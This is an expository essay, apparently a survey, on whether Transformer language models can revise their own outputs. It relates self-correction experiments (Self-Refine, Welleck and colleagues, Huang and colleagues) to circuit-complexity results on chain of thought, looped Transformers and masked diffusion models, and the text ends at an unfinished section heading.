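# Can Transformers revise their own outputs? Self-correction and the theory of what Transformers can compute

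## What self-correction is, and what it means to ask whether a Transformer can do it

In self-correction, a language model answers a question, reads its answer together with some comment on it, and answers again. Language models write text one small piece at a time, and nearly all current ones run on the Transformer, a neural network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Most research on self-correction is experimental. Researchers run the procedure on a set of questions and count the right answers before and after. In a separate, mathematical literature, researchers treat the Transformer as a model of computation, as earlier theorists treated automata and circuits, and prove which problems it can or cannot solve. Self-correction raises a separate question for these researchers because part of the network's input is now text that the network itself produced, including any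 mistakes it made.

### The loop and its feedback

Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of 17, 25 and 38, and it writes 70. It then receives a comment that the units add up to 20, so the carry is 2, not 1. The model now has the question, its first answer and the comment in its input, and it writes 80. This is one round of a correction loop, in which the model makes an attempt, receives feedback and tries again, with each attempt depending on the earlier ones.

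It matters whether the comment comes from the model or from outside it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the name *intrinsic self-correction* to revision in which the model relies only on its own abilities. The model writes the remark about the carry and decides whether to keep the 70 without outside help. *External feedback* comes from a person, another model, or a tool such as a calculator or compiler. A calculator that reports an error supplies a fact that the model may have had no way to work out, while the model's own comment supplies no such fact. Huang and colleagues see a paradox in intrinsic self-correction, since a model that can find its mistake might be expected not to make it. One possible resolution is that the second attempt has more computation available than the first, a difference that theory can make exact.

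External feedback can also enter a self-correction loop unnoticed. Two early methods from 2023, RCI (by Kim and colleagues) and Reflexion (by Shinn and colleagues), used the known correct answers to guide the loop. When Huang and colleagues followed this procedure, the loop stopped as soon as an attempt was correct, so later rounds couldn't change a correct answer. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two rounds. The improvement disappeared when the correct answers weren't used to guide the loop. Each question has five options, so a program that guessed at random among the options not yet ruled out would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds, raising the score to about 88%. Nearly all of the gain could therefore have come from being told which answers were wrong, without any reasoning about the mistakes.

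### A formula for the loop

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, wrote the loop down as a probability:

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) · p_θ(y | x, y₀, f(y₀)), summed over all y₀

Here x is the question, y₀ the first attempt and y the corrected answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and p₀(y₀ | x) is the probability that the *generator*, the model that makes first attempts, writes y₀ given x. The feedback on that attempt, f(y₀), may be a sentence, a compiler's error trace, or nothing at all. The last factor, p_θ(y | x, y₀, f(y₀)), is the probability that the *corrector* writes y given the question, the first attempt and the feedback, where θ denotes the corrector's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula sums over y₀ because many different first attempts can lead to the same final answer. There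 are far too many possible first attempts to compute this sum, so in practice one samples a single attempt and corrects it. In further rounds, the corrector revises its own last output using new feedback.

The generator and the corrector may be one network given two different instructions, or two networks. Welleck and colleagues trained a separate corrector. They had no dataset of drafts paired with corrections, so they built one by sampling many outputs for each question, scoring them, and pairing worse outputs with better ones. They favoured pairs in which the score rose a lot and the text changed little. The corrector learned to turn the worse output in each pair into the better one. They then added its outputs to the pool and repeated the process.

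In one of Welleck and colleagues' test problems, a woman grooms two dogs every day, at 20 minutes a dog, and the question is how many hours this takes in 30 days. The generator, which had to answer with a short program, multiplied 20 by 2 and by 30 and returned 1,200, the number of minutes. The corrector added a division by 60. Across GSM8K, the set of school word problems that includes this one, a single correction raised the share of right answers from 8.57% to 21.26%, with small models of 1.3 billion weights in both roles. When the corrector could change only the wrong answers, the share was 24.22%. The difference of about three points comes from right answers that the corrector made wrong, roughly a third of those the generator had got right. Accuracy still rose overall because the generator had got so many other answers wrong that the corrector could repair more than it spoiled.

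Explicit feedback helped further. On a mixture of easier arithmetic problems, the corrector reached 74.31% in five rounds without feedback and 81.76% with feedback from GPT-3, a larger model. However, GPT-3 was given the correct solution, so the feedback f could include information the corrector did not have. Welleck and colleagues offer the result only as a test of feasibility.

### From trained correctors to prompts

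In 2023 several groups showed that prompting alone could produce a self-correction loop, without training a corrector. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts to have a single model answer, comment on the answer, and rewrite it in light of the comment. The rewriting prompt contains every earlier attempt and comment in order, whereas the trained corrector of Welleck and colleagues receives only the latest, a difference that matters for theory. Similarly, in Reflexion the model writes a note on what went wrong in a failed trial and reads it before the next one.

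Self-Refine improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but the gains were very uneven. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones (74.6% against 25.4%), while on mathematics the three models that Madaan and colleagues tested gained only 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. They attribute the small gains on mathematics to poor feedback, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain was more than five points. The models could evidently make some use of being told they were wrong, but they could seldom detect their errors themselves.

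Self-Refine is now a standard entry in overviews such as *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which lists it among the ways to get better answers by using more computation when answering. Models may also correct themselves in the middle of a single response, with no separate request for a critique. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without special training in reasoning could recover from errors that researchers planted in their chain of reasoning. The two arrangements differ less for the network than for the user, because in both the earlier mistake is part of the input text and the network produces more text after it.

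### What the network does with its input

A Transformer receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers that encodes the token and its position. A layer then replaces every vector with a new one in two steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes these steps as follows.

The *attention* step moves information between positions. Each position uses its current vector to compute three more, called a query, a key and a value. The product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one, and position i then takes in the weighted average of all the values. In the example of the sum, the position where the new answer is about to appear can put most of its weight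 on the remark about the carry and on the digits of the question. After attention, each position carries out a small calculation by itself. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass*.

Each layer has its own weights, which are fixed after training. A model with 80 layers therefore applies the same 80 layers to a ten-token question and to a document of a hundred thousand tokens. The longer text gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no more sequential steps. This *fixed depth* is the source of most of the limits that theorists have found. If the steps of a calculation depend on each other and their number grows with the input, the model needs either a shortcut with a constant number of steps or several passes.

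An *autoregressive* model runs the network in several passes. If F(w) is the token that the network produces for the text w, then the input to the next pass is w followed by F(w), and so on. The model cannot delete text, though a program that runs it can cut old text before the next call, as happens when a corrector sees only the latest attempt. Later text also cannot change what the network computed for earlier text, because each position in such a model attends only to itself and the positions before it. The wrong answer 70 therefore stays in the text, and the 80 comes after it. Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, relies on the same mechanism, and the theorems about it are the closest existing results to a theory of correction.

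### What "can" means

The *expressiveness* of a network is the set of problems for which some choice of weights makes it correct on every input, of any length. To prove that a Transformer can add, a theorist writes down weights, usually by hand, and shows that the resulting network adds. The proof involves no data or training. Proving that a Transformer cannot do something requires showing that every possible choice of weights gets some input wrong.

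An impossibility result applies to every network of the kind described, including trained ones, whereas a possibility result shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find those weights, so a trained model could still write 70. Only experiment can settle how a particular model behaves on a particular question. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between formal results and the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

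The theorems depend on how one idealises the network. If every number inside it has a constant number of bits, a position cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input, because the weights become too small to represent. If the numbers have unlimited precision, the network can do things that no physical machine can. A common compromise is to let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length n. All these results also describe what happens as n grows without limit, whereas a real model has a maximum input length.

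### The yardstick

Theorists measure expressiveness by comparing networks with circuits. A circuit consists of gates that combine bits, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds closely to layers, since many gates can work in parallel, as many positions can, and depth counts the steps that must happen in sequence. A *complexity class* is the set of problems that can be solved with a given amount of some resource. Six classes are enough for the theory of self-correction.

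| Class | Resource | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, with gates that take a majority vote | Adding up a list of n binary numbers |
| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth with two-input gates | Finding the truth value of a logical formula when the values of its variables are given |
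| P | Polynomial time on an ordinary computer | Finding the output of a given circuit on a given input |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, for as long as it takes | Deciding who wins when two players take turns to set the variables of a formula, one trying to make it true and the other false |

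"Polynomial" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. For the circuit classes, one simple procedure must also produce the circuit for every input length, because otherwise a circuit could have answers built in that no program could find.

Each class contains the ones above it in the table. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit family can tell whether most of its input bits are 1. They have also proved that PSPACE contains problems outside NC1, and so outside TC0, because more problems can be solved with more memory. They have not proved that any two neighbouring classes from TC0 onwards are different. Kolaitis and Sengupta list even whether TC0 equals P as an open question, although hardly anyone expects the two to be equal. Many statements about what Transformers cannot do are therefore conditional, such as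 "no such network solves this problem, unless TC0 equals NC1".

How far to trust a result that depends on such a condition is partly a matter of expert judgement. The best-known case is whether P differs from NP. The theorist Lance Fortnow discusses it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on the blog Computational Complexity, using the problem of finding 300 people in a social network who are all friends with each other. A proof that P differs from NP would have to show, among much else, that no possible set of neural-network weights solves problems like this, and Fortnow sees no good approach. Anthropic proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026, but Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, that the proof brings no technique for separating the ordinary classes. Scott Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026),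 put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%.

That number had dipped to 95% a little earlier because OpenAI proved the exponential-time hypothesis false in October 2026. The hypothesis was a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula built from clauses of three variables each. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. The algorithm that refuted it is still far slower than polynomial, so P and NP may well still differ. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the results once derived from the hypothesis may still be true. However, the hypothesis no longer supports them. A limit on Transformers that rests on an unproved separation could lose its support in the same way, though the refutation does not affect TC0 ≠ NC1, which is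 a different assumption.

### The question in exact form

In round t, an autoregressive Transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed weights receives the question x, the attempts y₀ to yₜ₋₁ and the feedback on each of them, and outputs the next attempt yₜ. For which problems is there a choice of weights that makes the last attempt correct for every x?

The answer depends on the number of rounds and the length of the attempts, both of which may grow with n. It depends still more on what computes f. If the question is yes-or-no and f indicates without error whether an attempt was right, a network can solve every such problem in two attempts, including problems far beyond PSPACE, by answering "yes" and changing to "no" if the first answer was wrong. Because f supplies all of the computational power, a theorem about this loop would tell us nothing about Transformers. If the same network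 computes f instead, the loop gets no outside help, so anything it achieves beyond a single forward pass must come from the extra passes and the text they produce. The theory needs to cover each case between these two, establishing what a fixed-depth network can compute when its input includes its own attempts and the feedback on them.

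## What a model gains from rereading its own text

An intrinsic loop can gain only from its extra forward passes and the text they produce. Theorists have worked out how much that text is worth, mostly in research on chain of thought. The answer depends on how the amount of text grows with the length n of the question. For networks whose internal numbers have about log n bits, the main results are these:

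| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that some choice of weights solves |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| At most a constant times log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| A constant times n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

### Why a little text adds nothing

The limit on a single forward pass is proved by simulating the network with a circuit. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe building a small circuit for each operation in a layer and connecting these circuits in the order of the layers. Attention averages up to n numbers, which requires gates that take a majority vote. Because the number of layers is constant, the whole circuit has constant depth, so the problem it solves is in TC0. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial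 Problems* that if each number has only a constant number of bits, the network is limited further, to AC0.

A logarithmic number of tokens also leaves the network in TC0, but this is less obvious because the model makes log n passes in sequence, and log n grows without limit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) could at first show only that such a model stays within L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, which may be larger than TC0. They also found no concrete problem on which so short a chain helped. Li and colleagues tightened this bound to TC0. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) sketches a short proof.

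The proof starts by counting the texts the model could write. Suppose its vocabulary has two tokens and it writes log₂ n of them for a question of length n. For a question of length 1,024 it writes ten tokens, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible texts, as many as the question has symbols. In general, a vocabulary of k tokens and a chain of c·log₂ n tokens allow k^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ k) texts. Since c and k don't depend on n, this number is polynomial in n, and a circuit of polynomial size has room for all the texts.

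For each place in each candidate text, the circuit contains a copy of the subcircuit that simulates one forward pass. The copy takes the question and the candidate up to that place, and computes the token that the network would write next. Further gates check whether this token matches the one in the candidate. If the network always picks its highest-scoring token, only the text that it would write matches at every place. The circuit outputs the last token of that text. The copies can run in parallel because each already has a complete candidate, so the total depth is that of one forward pass plus a few gates.

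This circuit would be too large to build for a real model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a chain of log₂ n tokens would require about n^16.6 candidates. The construction proves only that a chain this short doesn't take the model into a larger class. The proof also fails for slightly longer chains. With (log₂ n)² tokens, the number of possible texts grows faster than any polynomial in n, even if the vocabulary has only two tokens.

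### How longer text carries a calculation

With a linear number of tokens, a model can recognise every *regular language*, meaning every set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once and changes state after each symbol. A model can imitate the automaton by writing down the state after every symbol. It looks up each new state in a table stored in its weights, using the state it has just written and the next input symbol.

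The hard part is finding the right symbol, because attention must go to exactly one position in a text of any length. A position can count by attending evenly to everything before it. If q of the first i positions carry a certain mark, the average is q/i. These averages are hard to compare because the same count gives different values at different positions. A count of three, for example, is 3/10 at position 10 and 3/12 at position 12. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. The network forms the vector (q/i, 1/i, −q/i, −1/i) and scales it to length one, which the normalisation step in a Transformer does anyway. Scaling removes the common factor 1/i, so the result depends only on q. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the counts are equal and smaller if they differ, so attention that picks the highest score finds the matching position.

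A model can use the same method to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads and writes symbols there. Each token records one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol now under the head, the network adds up all the past moves to get the head's position, finds the latest step at which the head was there, and takes the symbol written then. Older symbols remain in the text but don't affect the result. Simulating t steps takes t tokens, however little tape the machine uses, which is why erasing old text matters.

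So a polynomial number of tokens covers everything in P. The converse is easier to prove, because an ordinary computer can carry out polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. Together, these two results give the exact match in the last row of the table. Li and colleagues reached a similar result using circuits. They showed that with T tokens, a network can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. One can picture the model writing the value of one gate per token. Their networks need only a constant number of bits per number, provided the vectors grow with log n. In their experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially in networks with few layers.

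The possibility results assume an idealised network. In Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, each position splits its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions, whereas softmax always gives the others some weight. Each position attends only to earlier ones, not to itself, and the network can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits on what Transformers can compute do not depend on these assumptions. Softmax attention is probably not a serious obstacle to the possibility results. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax networks with log n bits can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought can be as long as needed.

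The advantage of a linear chain over a single pass depends on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1, which nobody is close to proving. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), explicit lower bounds against threshold circuits are known only up to a small constant depth, and proving a superpolynomial bound for TC0 in general remains a central open problem. If TC0 equals NC1, a single pass might recognise regular languages too, though a chain would still be a simple way to do it.

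### Blank tokens and repeated layers

A model that reads its own text gains more positions to compute with, and some of those positions hold results from earlier passes. Researchers can separate the two effects by giving the model extra positions with nothing in them.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) add a polynomial number of blank tokens after the question and prove that a network of fixed depth then solves exactly the problems in TC0. The network uses the blanks as working space. To test a statement about pairs of positions in an input of length n, for example, it can use n² blanks, one for each pair, and check all the pairs at once. Another layer then takes a vote over the results. Any problem in TC0 can be written as a formula built from such statements, and the network needs one layer for each level of the formula. All the blanks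 pass through the layers together, so they add no sequential steps. Any power beyond TC0 that a chain of thought provides must therefore come from the content of its tokens.

A looped Transformer adds sequential steps differently, by running the same block of layers repeatedly before it writes anything. With polynomially many blank padding tokens and about log^d n repetitions, it solves exactly the problems in TC^d, the class for majority circuits of depth log^d n instead of constant depth. Log n repetitions are enough to recognise regular languages and, with n³ blank tokens, to decide whether two points in a graph of n points are connected. By contrast, a model that writes log n tokens can still solve only problems in TC0.

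This difference arises because a repetition of the layers passes on far more information than a token does. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while a repetition passes on every vector at every position. No polynomial-size list could contain all the states that might result, so the candidate-checking circuit has no counterpart for loops. But if the number of repetitions is only some power of log n, the network stays within NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P.

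Loops can also imitate written steps, given extra resources. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, discuss a construction that reproduces m steps of chain of thought in m repetitions. It also needs m additional positions, wider vectors and more attention heads, so they caution against crediting the result to the repetitions alone.

### Correction loops as chains of thought

These theorems have consequences for self-correction, although none of them is about it directly. In an intrinsic loop of R rounds, the model writes m tokens per round, counting both its comment and its new attempt. Each token comes from a forward pass over the question and the text so far, exactly as in a chain of thought of R × m tokens. The surrounding program may insert fixed instructions between rounds, such as a request to review the answer, but a network could write these itself using a constant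 number of extra tokens per round. If the generator and the corrector are separate networks, one larger network can contain both and switch between them. If the program drops old attempts, a network that keeps them can give them no attention.

So whatever an intrinsic loop can solve, some Transformer can solve with a single chain of about the same length. This follows from the definitions and theorems above, but the papers do not state it. A few rounds of one-word answers, or even log n rounds, can therefore solve only problems in TC0. If the rounds write out enough working, the loop can solve every problem in P. The class of solvable problems depends on the total amount of text, not on how it is divided into rounds. Even n rounds of one-word answers could exceed TC0 only if the words served as notes for later passes, like the states of the automaton, and not simply as guesses at the answer.

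The text a model writes between two attempts limits how much more computation can go into the second attempt than into the first. This gives a more exact answer to the paradox that Huang and colleagues saw in intrinsic self-correction. When Madaan and colleagues tested ChatGPT on mathematics problems, it usually commented that everything looked good. Such a comment adds a few tokens and no intermediate results.

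A few short rounds may still help a particular model. TC0 includes networks of every constant depth, so the theorems don't rule out that a 32-layer model solves more problems with two passes than with one. The second pass can build on the token that the first pass computed with 32 layers, so the benefit is like that of adding a fixed number of layers. It may raise accuracy on questions of ordinary length, but for some problems it disappears as the questions get longer.

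The deduction also concerns only which weights exist, not which ones training finds. Asking a trained model to look for mistakes may lead it to write something useful that it would not have written otherwise, even though a better-trained model would not have needed the request. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, also distinguishes an architecture's capacity from a trained model's behaviour, and points out that intermediate text may be wrong or have no effect on the answer. Boman proposes comparing a direct answer with answers given after four kinds of text: the model's own working, correct working, slightly corrupted working, and irrelevant text of the same length. Irrelevant text is also a useful control for self-correction, because if it raised accuracy as much as the model's own critique did, the critique's content would not explain the gain. Boman reports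 no results from such a test.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE, and someone swaps two of them at a time. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2 gives BACDE, then swapping 2 and 3 gives BCADE, and then swapping 1 and 5 gives ECADB. The model receives a list of n swaps and must give the final order.

With two cups, this would be easy for a single pass, since all that matters is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With five cups, the order of the swaps matters too. The cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track them, and the problem is regular. But it is among the hardest regular problems, and no network of fixed depth solves it for every n unless TC0 equals NC1. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this holds.

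#### A single pass

A single pass can still handle lists up to a certain length. Its layers can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about log₂ n stages for n swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for 262,144. A real model's depth may be less of an obstacle than the theorem about unlimited length suggests, if training produces such weights.

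They tested this on a close relative of the cup problem, in which each step is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences. For each depth, they recorded the furthest position in a sequence at which the best network was still at least 95% accurate. Doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the construction. Widening the network helped far less, since doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven steps. Training directly on long sequences failed, but training succeeded when they began with sequences of length two and repeatedly doubled the length.

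#### Short retries

If the list is too long for one pass, the model writes an order, the program asks it to think again, and it writes another. On the second attempt it has the same list of swaps and the five letters it wrote, but no information about whether those letters are right. Even with a logarithmic number of such retries, the computation stays in TC0. For any fixed weights, the last retry is therefore wrong on some lists, again unless TC0 equals NC1.

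External feedback would change this. The model can tell from the number of swaps whether the final order is an even or an odd rearrangement, which leaves 60 candidates. If it were reliably told after each attempt whether the order was right, it could try the candidates one by one and finish within 60 attempts, regardless of the number of swaps. The feedback would supply the missing computation by ruling out a candidate after each wrong attempt, whereas a retry without feedback rules out none.

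#### Writing the order after every swap

The model can instead write the order after each swap: BACDE, then BCADE, then ECADB, and so on. Each new order depends only on the last one and the next swap. There are 120 orders and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case, and the depth required does not grow with the number of swaps. For 1,000 swaps, the model writes 5,000 letters. A deeper model could write less. If it can combine 64 swaps in one pass, it needs to write the order only about 16 times.

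A correction loop could follow the same procedure if each round applied the next group of swaps to the order from the previous round. The loop would then be a chain of thought split into rounds, with each round producing an intermediate result. If the model instead produces a new final order each round, it uses as many passes, but each pass gets much less useful information from the one before.

### One long chain against many short ones

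A user can also sample many short answers independently and take the most common one, instead of extending one text. Each sample takes little computation, and the samples can all run at the same time. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared this parallel computation with the sequential kind and found a task on which matching one long chain can take exponentially many short ones.

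The task uses a graph, a set of points joined by lines, which consists of two separate parts that look the same. The model receives the lines in random order, a starting point s and two target points, exactly one of which is in the same part as s. It must say which target can be reached from s, and a random guess is right half the time.

Their first theorem assumes that L is not contained in TC0, which theorists generally expect. A Transformer with a chain of polynomial length can then solve every case by searching outwards from s. But if each chain has only a constant number of tokens, then on some arbitrarily large graphs a majority vote over polynomially many chains beats chance by at most a margin that shrinks to zero. The proof shows that the whole vote is in TC0. Each short chain is in TC0 once its random choices are treated as part of the input, the vote adds one majority gate, and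 suitable random choices can be built into the circuit in advance. This also extends the earlier conclusion about retries, since a constant number of short retries stays in TC0 even if the model samples its tokens, as long as it gives the right answer reliably more than half the time.

This theorem covers only chains of constant length, and it does not yield the exponential gap in the title. To get that gap, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the Transformer with a simpler model of search, in which each step of the chain reveals the neighbours of one point. They considered graphs with a series of d junctions, where two routes lead from each junction to the next, one of l steps and one of 2l. The shortest path has ld steps, but nothing at a junction shows which route is shorter. A search with slightly more than 2ld steps almost always succeeds. A search about a quarter shorter, with slightly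 fewer than 1.5ld steps, has an advantage over guessing that shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a vote needs exponentially many such searches to compensate.

The exponential result is weaker evidence about Transformers than the first theorem, because it assumes that a Transformer with a chain of thought can search only in this step-by-step way. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of this and support it with experiments. They trained small four-layer networks on graphs with up to five stages, where each stage had a short route, a long route and a dead end. One network learned from examples of only the shortest path, and another from complete depth-first searches, which list points in the order the search first reaches them, including those on wrong turns.

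On the five-stage graphs, the network trained on complete searches always found a valid route, while the one trained on shortest paths scored 0.0%. The second network evidently could not look ahead at a junction, because its success rate across graphs of different sizes matched that of a search that picks its turns at random. Such a search would follow the shortest path on a five-stage graph once in 768 tries. Sampling the network repeatedly and keeping any valid route helped only as much as that rate predicts. It would therefore take hundreds of short chains to have a good chance of matching a single long chain, even with a checker that recognises a valid route.

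Larger models showed a similar pattern on a two-stage graph. Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did very well with a long chain of thought but little better than guessing without one. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to beat chance, partly because they used many of these to describe their approach, and voting became useful only after that point.

Training can also lengthen a model's chains of thought. Mirtaheri and colleagues started with a network trained on paths that were direct but not always the shortest, then retrained it on only those of its outputs that contained a valid route. After four rounds of retraining, its success rate on three-stage graphs had risen from 21.16% to 92.02%, and its chains had grown longer. Some of the outputs used for retraining included backtracking, which the original examples did not.

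It is unclear how far the advantage extends beyond this task, because the graphs were designed to need many dependent steps and other problems may not. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that extra length helped less once a chain was long enough for the task, and that generating more samples could then be a better use of computation. Long chains require more computation per token, since the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text length.

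The result favours correction loops over independent retries only if later rounds continue the work of earlier ones. The simplest graph in the same study has two separate paths of 102 points each, with s at one end of a path and the targets at the far ends. In the step-by-step model, 101 steps are enough to reach a target, while 50 steps leave the answer at exactly even odds. With 50 steps per round, a correction loop that continues from the last point reached finds the target in the third round, whereas one that restarts at s and follows the same 50 points each time gives no better an answer in the tenth round than in the first.

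## What changes when old text can be rewritten or erased

A model that can only add to its text uses more memory with every attempt. Suppose it has to colour a map of 100 regions with three colours so that no neighbours match, and it tries possible colourings one by one in a fixed order. A person with a pencil and an eraser needs room for only one colouring at a time. An autoregressive model keeps every failed colouring in its context, the text it reads at each forward pass, even though it no longer needs them. Simulating a Turing machine with chain of thought has the same drawback.

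Correction loops differ in how much earlier text they keep. The prompt in Self-Refine grows with each round, while Welleck and colleagues' corrector receives only the latest attempt, so its input stays about the same length.

Most of the theory about erasing concerns *masked diffusion models*, a newer kind of language model. Such a model starts with the question followed by a row of blanks, called masks. In each step, it runs one forward pass over the whole text and fills some of the blanks, in any order and often several at once. A standard masked diffusion model never changes a position it has filled, so it cannot correct itself any more than an autoregressive model can. It can already fill blanks, so to revise its text it only needs to be able to turn filled positions back into blanks.

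### The limit without erasing

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, proved that a standard masked diffusion model with room for S tokens can solve only problems that an ordinary computer solves in about S³ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The model takes at most S steps because each step fills at least one blank, and each step takes about S² operations because every position may attend to every other. The limit for autoregressive models is closer to S² because they don't recompute the vectors of earlier text. With a context of polynomial length, both kinds of model can therefore solve only problems in P.

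Filling blanks in any order doesn't change this. If a masked diffusion model fills one blank per step, a left-to-right model can reproduce the process by writing each token with its position, so that attention can look tokens up by position. This takes only a constant factor more text and a few more layers, provided the left-to-right model has the same two-way attention and blank padding.

Filling several blanks at once saves time. For example, a masked diffusion model can determine in about log n steps whether two points of a graph are connected. But the text it needs still grows with the total work (the number of parallel processors times the number of steps), because every intermediate result stays in the text permanently.

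### Blanking a position and filling it again

Yang and colleagues propose *any-process generation*, in which the model can also blank, insert and delete. For each position, the network outputs a suggested token, as before, and a control bit for blanking. The rule has three cases:

- If the bit is 1, the position becomes blank, whatever it held.
- If the bit is 0 and the position is blank, the model writes the suggested token there.
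- If the bit is 0 and the position holds a token, the token stays.

A model that has written 70 as the sum of 17, 25 and 38 can correct it in two steps. First it sets the bit at the 7 to 1, which replaces the 7 with a blank. Then it fills the blank with 8, so the text reads 80 and contains no trace of the mistake. Two more bits let the model insert a blank after a position and delete a blank, so the text can grow and shrink. All this requires only three small additional outputs on the network.

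With these operations, the context only needs to be as large as the memory of the algorithm the model runs. If a parallel computer solves a problem in T steps with S cells of memory, some any-process model solves it in a constant times T steps with a constant times S tokens. In the construction, one part of the text serves as the computer's memory and another holds the state of its processors. At every step, each memory position takes a new value if a processor is writing to its address, and otherwise keeps the old one.

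A context of polynomial length is then enough for every problem in PSPACE, instead of only those in P, but solving them may take exponentially many steps. The map of 100 regions has 3¹⁰⁰ colourings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and a model that tried a billion per second could need some 10³¹ years. The exponential improvement that Yang and colleagues say brings many NP-hard problems within reach applies only to memory. The model still takes as many steps as the algorithm it imitates, and every known algorithm for NP-hard problems is slow in the worst case.

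When the number of steps and the space are both polynomial, erasing does not enlarge the class of solvable problems. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) studied an idealised model that may replace tokens in positions it has already filled. Within these limits, it can solve only problems in P, which chain of thought already covers. They also proved that a model that cannot replace tokens can imitate one that can, if it gets more space. For polynomial-time computations, erasing therefore only saves memory, though that saving can still determine whether a real model with a limited context finishes.

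The same reasoning applies to correction loops. If a corrector sees only the question and the latest attempt, each attempt can hold the complete tape of a Turing machine, and each round can carry out one step on it. Given enough rounds, such a loop can solve every problem in PSPACE with attempts of polynomial length. A loop that keeps all its attempts within a context of polynomial length can solve only problems in P. But a corrector that sees only the latest attempt must be able to tell from it what to try next. If it tries colourings in a fixed order, the current one shows which have already failed. A model that guesses afresh each time has no such record and may repeat an answer it has already rejected.

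### Diffusion steps and repeated layers

Svete and Sabharwal reached their results by proving that masked diffusion models and looped Transformers with blank padding solve the same problems in the same number of steps, up to a logarithmic factor in space. One diffusion step corresponds to one repetition of the Transformer's layers, and the diffusion model's blanks correspond to the Transformer's padding.

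A diffusion model needs the extra space because each of its steps passes on only tokens, while a repetition passes on whole vectors. To carry the same information, the diffusion model must spread each vector over several tokens. The vectors here have about log n entries with a constant number of bits each, so about log n tokens per vector are enough.

With a constant number of steps and polynomial space, a masked diffusion model solves exactly the problems in AC0. Each additional factor of log n in the number of steps multiplies the depth of the corresponding circuits by log n. An autoregressive model that writes only about log n tokens cannot track the five cups from the previous section through n swaps, unless TC0 equals NC1. A masked diffusion model can do it in about log n steps with a number of blanks proportional to n. Each step combines neighbouring groups of swaps, as the layers of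 a deep enough network can in a single pass. So a few rounds may help a model a great deal if each round writes many intermediate results in parallel.

### Sudoku from a hundred puzzles

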